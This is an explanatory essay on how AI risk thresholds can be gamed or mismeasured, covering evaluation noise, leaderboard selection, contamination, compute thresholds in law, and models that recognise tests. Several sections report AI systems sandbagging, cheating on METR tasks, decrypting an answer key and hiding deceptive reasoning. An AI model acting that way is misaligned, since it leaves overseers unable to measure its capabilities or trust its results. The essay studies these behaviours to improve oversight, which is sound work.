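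The measured party can also be the AI model itself. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists sandbagging to avoid the restrictions that a high score would trigger as one of its risks. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned model and then decides whether to deploy another. The model gains only if the deployed copy misbehaves. If it can distinguish testing from deployment, it can behave well in the test and misbehave once deployed.

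A model that can't tell the test from deployment has to follow the same policy in both. If it always misbehaves, it fails the test, and if it never does, it gains nothing from deployment. Its best policy is to misbehave at random half the time. If the evaluator deploys every model that passes, this gives it a ½ × ½, or 25%, chance of passing the test and then misbehaving in deployment, compared with 100% for a model that recognises the test.

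### When gaming destroys information

Moving the pass line to 1.08 works because every developer can shift its score by the same known amount. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses this situation using a statistician who predicts an outcome from data that people can inflate. If the prediction gives the data a weight of β, inflating them by an amount a raises the prediction by βa. If the inflation costs κa²/2, everyone inflates by β/κ, whatever their true value. Each prediction is then too high by β²/κ, and the statistician can subtract that amount from all of them. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate their data, the shift is proportional to the true value, and the statistician lowers the weight instead.

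After the correction, nobody gains from manipulation, but people keep spending resources on it because anyone who stopped would receive a prediction that was too low.

Correction becomes much harder when people differ in how well they can game. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write a person's observed data as

x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the "natural action", what the person would do if no decision depended on it, and γ is their gaming ability. β is the weight the decision-maker puts on the data, and m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. If everyone has the same γ, the decision-maker can infer η exactly from x. If γ varies, a high x can come from a high η or a high γ, and the decision-maker can't tell which.

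Suppose m and both variances equal 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated. Then x accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in η. If the decision-maker gives the data full weight (β = 1), that share is 50%. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond will settle at about 0.68, where the share is 68%. Frankel and Kartik show that it is better to commit to a lower weight, about 0.59, because people then game less and the share rises to 74%. Someone looking only at the resulting data would want to raise the weight to 0.74, but people would then game more. *Muddled Information* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik, has a related result: higher stakes make behaviour reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. A pass line has no weight to reduce, but a rule-maker could lower the stakes by making it trigger a further check instead of an expensive duty.

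Suppose gaming is uneven in the running example, so that half of all developers lower their scores by 1 and the other half don't lower theirs, regardless of how capable their models are. The average shift is still 0.5, so a rule-maker who corrects for the average will again set the pass line at 1.08. A model reported at 1.08 might have an honest score of 1.08, with about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, or an honest score of 2.08, with about a 23% chance. About 17% of dangerous models pass, compared with 9% if every developer shifts by 0.5. About 17% of the honest developers' models fail, instead of 8%.

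A measure can lose more predictive power when some people game it than when everyone does. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) studies borrowers who can inflate their data by a fixed amount, each at a private cost. If they all do it, the lender can restore the data's full predictive power by lowering every credit score equally. When the data are a strong enough predictor of repayment, the lender may do best by increasing the reward for gaming until everyone takes part. This result depends on borrowers being able to inflate their data by only one amount. AI developers can choose how far to push a score, so the result would be a poor reason to encourage them to game evaluations.

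Gaming can also improve a prediction. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this can happen when the ease of manipulation correlates with the outcome of interest, because the manipulation is then a signal. With dangerous capabilities, the correlation probably makes the prediction worse, because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising a test and hiding what it can do. This would lower the most dangerous models' scores the most.

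### Honest improvement and gaming

A developer can also respond to a threshold in the way the rule-maker hopes. Under a ceiling on virology scores, it might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model knows less virology. This is honest improvement, because it serves the rule's goal as well as lowering the score. The developer may have the same motive as one that games the test, and good intentions don't prevent gaming either. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

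Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competition in which all improvement is honest. Developers spend money on skills such as mathematics and coding, which produces real capability, and each tries to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible. Using data from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Raman and colleagues found that developers improved more in categories where they lagged. Honest competition would produce this pattern, but people's preferences are also a proxy, so a developer that had learned to write more appealing answers without making them more accurate could produce it too.

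The developer in the running example brings a model's score down from 2.08 to 1.58. If it does so entirely by gaming, the model has about a 23% chance of being dangerous. If it instead reduces the model's real capability by 0.5, the reported score is the same, but the expected capability falls to 1.16 and the chance of the model being dangerous falls to about 3%.

Most developers would probably both reduce capability and game the score. Suppose that reducing capability by a costs κ₁a²/2 and gaming the score by g costs κ₂g²/2. A developer minimizes the cost of a given total shift by equalizing the marginal costs, so that κ₁a = κ₂g. If κ₁ is four times κ₂, the developer gets 0.1 of its 0.5 shift from real change and 0.4 from gaming, and the chance of danger is about 16%. If inspections raised κ₂ to equal κ₁, a developer that still wanted the full shift would split it evenly, and the chance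 of danger would fall to about 10%.

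## Evaluation scores: noise, selective reporting and test-aware models

The running example assumes one well-behaved error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Real evaluations have several sources of error, some accidental and some deliberate, and researchers have measured many of them since 2025.

### Few questions and unstable runs

A short test gives an imprecise score. If a model can solve a fraction p of a large pool of similar tasks, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 hard software tasks in Anthropic's check for autonomy, or 46.7%, so the standard error was about 7.4 percentage points. The threshold of 50% was less than half a standard error away, so the model could easily have crossed it on 45 other tasks of the same difficulty.

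This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on the theorem usually makes error bars much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 newer cybersecurity challenges from start to finish, so the estimate of p and its standard error are both 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives, including Bayesian methods. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after 13 failures there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below about 19%, so the model could still succeed once in every six or seven attempts.

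Scores change from one run to the next even when the tasks stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools. They tested three models, each with two versions of that software and at two settings, and ran every configuration ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One configuration's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

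Setting a model's temperature to zero should make its output deterministic, but the standard deviation between runs was still as high as 1.8 points. Rounding and the way servers batch requests cause small differences, often within the first few per cent of an attempt, and the agent then reaches a different solution. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

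An average score can be stable across runs while individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a mid-range model on 32 test points. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 15 points in every run, failed 1 in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16.

How we count such unstable results matters when a capability is dangerous. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Developers usually report a figure like the 34.4%, but an attacker who can check the results and try again succeeds at a rate closer to 52.9%.

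Noise also matters more when the models being compared perform similarly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six combinations of model and agent software each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. In comparisons of two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

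Even if we generously treat the whole 0.0095 as the standard deviation of true quality, the reliability of a single run is only about 0.44, compared with 0.8 in the running example. But Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations averaged from about 16% to 64%, so one run is enough to tell the best from the worst.

### Faulty questions

Rerunning a test averages out the variation between runs, but a faulty question can produce the same wrong result every time. In 2026 OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks for such faults. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, uses hidden tests to check a model's bug fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems, out of 500, that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in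 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, and faults are probably more common among those. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. When a score must stay below a limit, overly strict tests cause the dangerous kind of error, because they reject correct solutions and can hide a model's capability. It isn't clear how many of Anthropic's 45 hard tasks have such tests.

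OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and engineers reviewing them in parallel judged 249 broken. OpenAI reports these counts as 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, which assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, although nobody reviewed those in the same depth. As shares of the flagged tasks, the figures would be 70% and 87%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole public set is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

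Some of these faults raise scores because the tests check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agent review in 4.1%. The highest pass rate that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, which would mean the top model passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count raises that minimum to 105.

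A model that passes a coding test may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Choosing which model to publish

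LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, turns visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models into scores. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model with score a beats a model with score b with probability

1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some developers test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta that were tested between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the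 leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

They also tried private testing themselves, submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was within the expected noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise, an effect known as the winner's curse. The intervals were roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard deviations too high, or a little over 20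 points.

The practical effect of selection on scores is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objects that such numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 is 1.87 above it. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

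These estimates partly measure different things. Some of the best variant's lead is luck, which new votes gradually remove. The rest reflects visitors' real preference for its answers, which new votes will confirm. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find their best model this way, whereas Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will tailor models to one leaderboard. More votes can't settle that disagreement, because votes are only a proxy for quality.

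The operators' first public reply, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, was that developers can't simply report their highest score, because the site publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison found this disappointing. A developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, still lets every developer test several variants, but the site now marks the score of any model tested before its release as preliminary until enough people have voted on it afterwards. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but not for models tailored to the leaderboard.

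### Contamination

Private testing also lets a developer see what kinds of questions visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI judge, so the result is not certain to hold for votes from real people.

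*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways contamination happens. When developers collect training data from the web, they may accidentally include a benchmark's files or blog posts that discuss the solutions. They may also add test questions on purpose to get a higher score. The inflated scores look much the same, but only deliberate contamination is adversarial.

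In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's text, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly identified the later version of the software in which the parameter appeared.

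If GPT-5.2 produced all 31 solutions from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score. OpenAI's evidence doesn't prove that it did, since a good programmer might guess some of the missing requirements. But the evidence does show that all three companies' models had been trained on at least some of the test.

Researchers can measure contamination more directly if they have the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that look different from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample from the initial stage. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in the programming test CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP,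 another programming test. The usual filters, which mostly look for matching text, together removed only about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles that Olmo 3's developers had used to report its performance. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and then tested it on both halves. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, including the one whose duplicates it had never seen. Training on merely similar texts made hardly any difference. In another experiment, they mixed the duplicates with other data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of the rate in real training data. Accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

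This is good evidence that a model can learn the style of a test from a few examples. But we shouldn't read the 10 to 11 points as the typical inflation of a published score, because Spiesberger and colleagues created those duplicates artificially and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in their search of Olmo 3's data. They also used a second benchmark to show that the gain was specific to MuSR. Olmo 3 didn't improve on it, but it scored only 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, so the second benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement.

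Outsiders rarely have access to the training data of commercial models, so they have to look for indirect signs of contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method works consistently across types of contamination and stages of training. So we can rarely rule out contamination, even when we find no sign of it.

### Models that exploit or recognise a test

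A model can also affect its own score during the test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked whether the programs from their 312 runs followed the rules about data. Ten did not, for example because the agent had trained the program on records meant only for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so someone who kept the best of the 312 results would have picked one that broke the rules. Excluding the ten lowers the best AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695. They make no claim about why the agents broke the rules.

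They also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a user repeatedly pressed an agent to raise its score on a public file of labelled data. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the experiment found 403 runs in which the agent raised the score through a shortcut. More capable models did this more often, and agents did it sooner under more pressure. Explicitly telling the agents not to use the labels mostly stopped it. The rate at which a model exploits a test therefore depends partly on how testers word their instructions.

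Exploitation sometimes begins with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. It was a released model, and nobody had trained it to do this.

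Correcting for unintended solutions changed the overall scores only slightly. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check found three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways, which lowered its main score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A similar check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nine, and Anthropic lowered that score from 74.72% to 74.01%. These cases did not necessarily all involve the model recognising the test.

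Recognising a test can also lead to sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reproduces an example from Claude 3.7. The test included documents saying that a model would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on biology questions. Claude 3.7 worked out the correct answers, then planned to get some wrong to stay under the limit. It then began to suspect that the test was really of its ethics, and it submitted the correct answers. The final score was accurate, and the testers had designed the situation to tempt the model, but a released model had still thought of sandbagging and planned it without being trained to.

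Other evidence comes from systems that researchers trained or evolved in experiments. It shows what can happen, but not how often released models do it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes an experiment in which researchers wanted to stop evolving computer programs from replicating quickly, and checked their replication speed during certain periods. The programs evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. They couldn't plan, so selection alone had produced the behaviour. In another experiment, OpenAI penalised a reasoning model whenever it wrote down deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide the reasoning but kept the behaviour.

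*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* reports tests of 11 open-weight models in more than 1,000 simulated scenarios. The prompts avoided words such as "test" and "benchmark" to make the models less likely to notice they were being tested. The researchers detected risky behaviour in 14.45% to 72.72% of cases, depending on the model, with much lower rates in newer generations than in older ones.

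The researchers suggest that the detection rate may have fallen because newer models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them, but it would also fall if the models had become safer. The rates combine seven types of risk, including deception and reward hacking, so they don't measure sandbagging alone.

None of these cases shows a released model deliberately lowering its final score on a real dangerous-capability test, and Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging might leave no trace except a low score. Looking for it requires statistical tests or other evidence besides the score.

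A calculation in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* shows how much could depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code 1% of the time. A misaligned model would then pass 1,000 tests in a row with probability 0.99^1000, so if the model passes them all, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the chance stays at 50% even after the model passes.

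Partial recognition can be almost as bad. If a misaligned model recognises 99% of the tests, only about 10 of the 1,000 give us any information. It has a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance of passing all 10, so a perfect score lowers the probability that the model is misaligned only from 50% to about 47%.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended mostly on how METR scored exploitation. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

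METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On METR's standard agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested. METR reports an estimate for each of the three obvious ways to treat the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
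|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The intervals reflect sampling error, the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and attempts. This error was large even before cheating became a problem. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The newer model's interval is widest when METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, because this leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

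The spread between 11.3, 71 and 270 hours has a different cause, which is entirely how each estimate treats cheating. All three use the same model's attempts at the same set of tasks. More tasks would narrow the intervals, but we would still have to decide whether a cheating attempt should count. Someone who saw only the standard estimate and its interval would conclude that 71 hours was very unlikely.

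A simplified example shows why the treatment has such a large effect. Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls off with length. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in four and cheats in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if we discard those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. With b = 1, these rates imply horizons of about 7, 12 and 24 hours. With b = 0.5, so that success falls off more slowly, they imply about 3, 9 and 36 hours. A few disputed attempts at long tasks can therefore change the estimate many times over.

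Something similar had happened on a smaller scale with o3. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount that METR found exploitation in only 7 of that model's 164 attempts at one set of tasks, but counting those 7 as successes would have put its score well beyond expert performance.

Each way of scoring attempts where the model cheated assumes something about how it would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes the model would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well as it did on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which overestimates the model's ability if it tends to cheat when it is stuck.

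Anthropic's work on BrowseComp gives a rough idea of how a model might do on a second attempt without cheating. In the multi-agent versions of the test, Anthropic flagged 11 problems for each of two models, removed the leaked answers and ran the problems again. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved 8 of its 11 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 5, compared with about 87% and 83% of the whole benchmark. The flagged problems may therefore have been harder than average, but the models could often solve them without the leak. The samples are very small, and finding facts on the web is unlike a long programming task. But if GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly, its score without cheating would fall between the score that counts every cheating attempt as a failure and the score that counts every one as a success.

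How cheating is scored could decide whether a rule applies. If a rule required stronger safeguards above a horizon of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate and its entire interval would fall below the threshold under METR's standard method. Under either of the other methods, the estimate would be above it. Counting cheating as failure is strict when a high score is an achievement, but it is lenient under a ceiling because it lowers the score of a model that may well have been able to do the task.

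METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it notes that 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

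METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. The model misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

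## Training-compute thresholds: drift and avoidance

GPT-5.6 Sol distorted METR's estimates by cheating, but a model can't distort its training compute that way. A developer can add up the operations in a training run, and the model can't lower the total by deliberately underperforming on tests. However, the total is a much cruder guide to danger than a good test, and its relation to capability has changed quickly since lawmakers first wrote thresholds.

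### Counting the operations

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a model on the market estimates its training compute itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two formulas. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed they achieve on average. The second formula starts from the model:

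C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Another two trillion tokens would bring the total just over it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 10,300 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

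The Commission accepts any estimate the company believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large body of data | Yes |
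| The developer's own later training, such as fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for the new one to imitate | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

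Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold. They argue that scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training alone, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to remeasure it each time. They also point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. This last argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now use far more compute for later training.

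### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure currently available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. Compute is connected to risk through a series of inexact relationships. Models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and their failures matter more because more people rely on them.

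Their other arguments are practical. Developers have to reserve chips before a large training run, so they can estimate its compute before the model exists. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies the cost of complying.

A developer that trains with less compute to escape a rule also gets a weaker model, so it reduces the risk instead of gaming the rule. This holds only if the model's design and training method stay the same. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they see this as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention.

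They conclude that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and closer examination, and other evidence, such as capability tests, should determine which safeguards the model needs.

Thresholds also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's threshold and the former US one both relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres, and if a run were split between several cloud companies, none of them would have records of the whole run.

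### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act treats such models as posing systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The presumption has no second condition, such as a minimum revenue.

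A developer can contest the presumption only by showing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones or otherwise poses no systemic risk, and promising good safeguards is not enough. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A July 2026 amendment postponed many of the Act's other rules, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the systemic-risk duties stayed on schedule.

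California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, signed in September 2025, is meant to address catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its training-compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

California also has a revenue condition. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report describing a model's intended uses and restrictions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, among other duties. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't escape these duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.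 But revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of the danger its models pose. A start-up with wealthy investors could train a model well above 10^26 operations while earning very little.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, questioning whether the threshold should depend on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks.

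### Equal compute, unequal capability

Two models can use the same amount of compute and differ in capability. The Commission's annex lists one model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, and another with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion. Each used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but one could be more capable, especially if it had better data. Specialised models are a more extreme case. The Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, although it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that normally indicates one.

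This is ordinary proxy error, and it leads to regressional failure. Suppose we use compute instead of the test in the running example, and the error in compute has a standard deviation of 1, twice the test's. The reliability of compute is then only 0.5. With the threshold at 2, where danger begins, about 36% of dangerous models fall below the threshold, compared with 27% for the test. The models that compute misses are those that do unusually well for the amount of compute used to train them.

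A safety margin can allow for this kind of error. If the relation between compute and capability did not change, the same population of models would give the same error rates every year.

### When the relation moves

The relationship between training compute and model capability has changed since the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 analysis that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. More pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers have since found several other ways to improve models, and these differ greatly in how much improvement they give per operation.

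Reasoning training teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training that likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. These compute figures are guesses by outsiders, and some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, rather than from training.

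DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the comparison is within one training run. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The EU's total would include this compute but would weight every operation equally, whether it came from pre-training or reinforcement learning.

At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with fourfold to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't last long, because reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up with pre-training within five months. After that, it could keep growing at the same rate only if total spending did too.

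Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one, also changes the relation between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The EU doesn't count the larger model's training toward the student's total, so that total can be far smaller than the compute the student's abilities depend on. The EU also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, although OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

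Synthetic data is a partial exception because the EU counts the compute used to generate it toward a model's training compute if the data are private. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. But models now also filter data and build practice environments for other models, and it is less clear how the rules apply to the compute used for that work.

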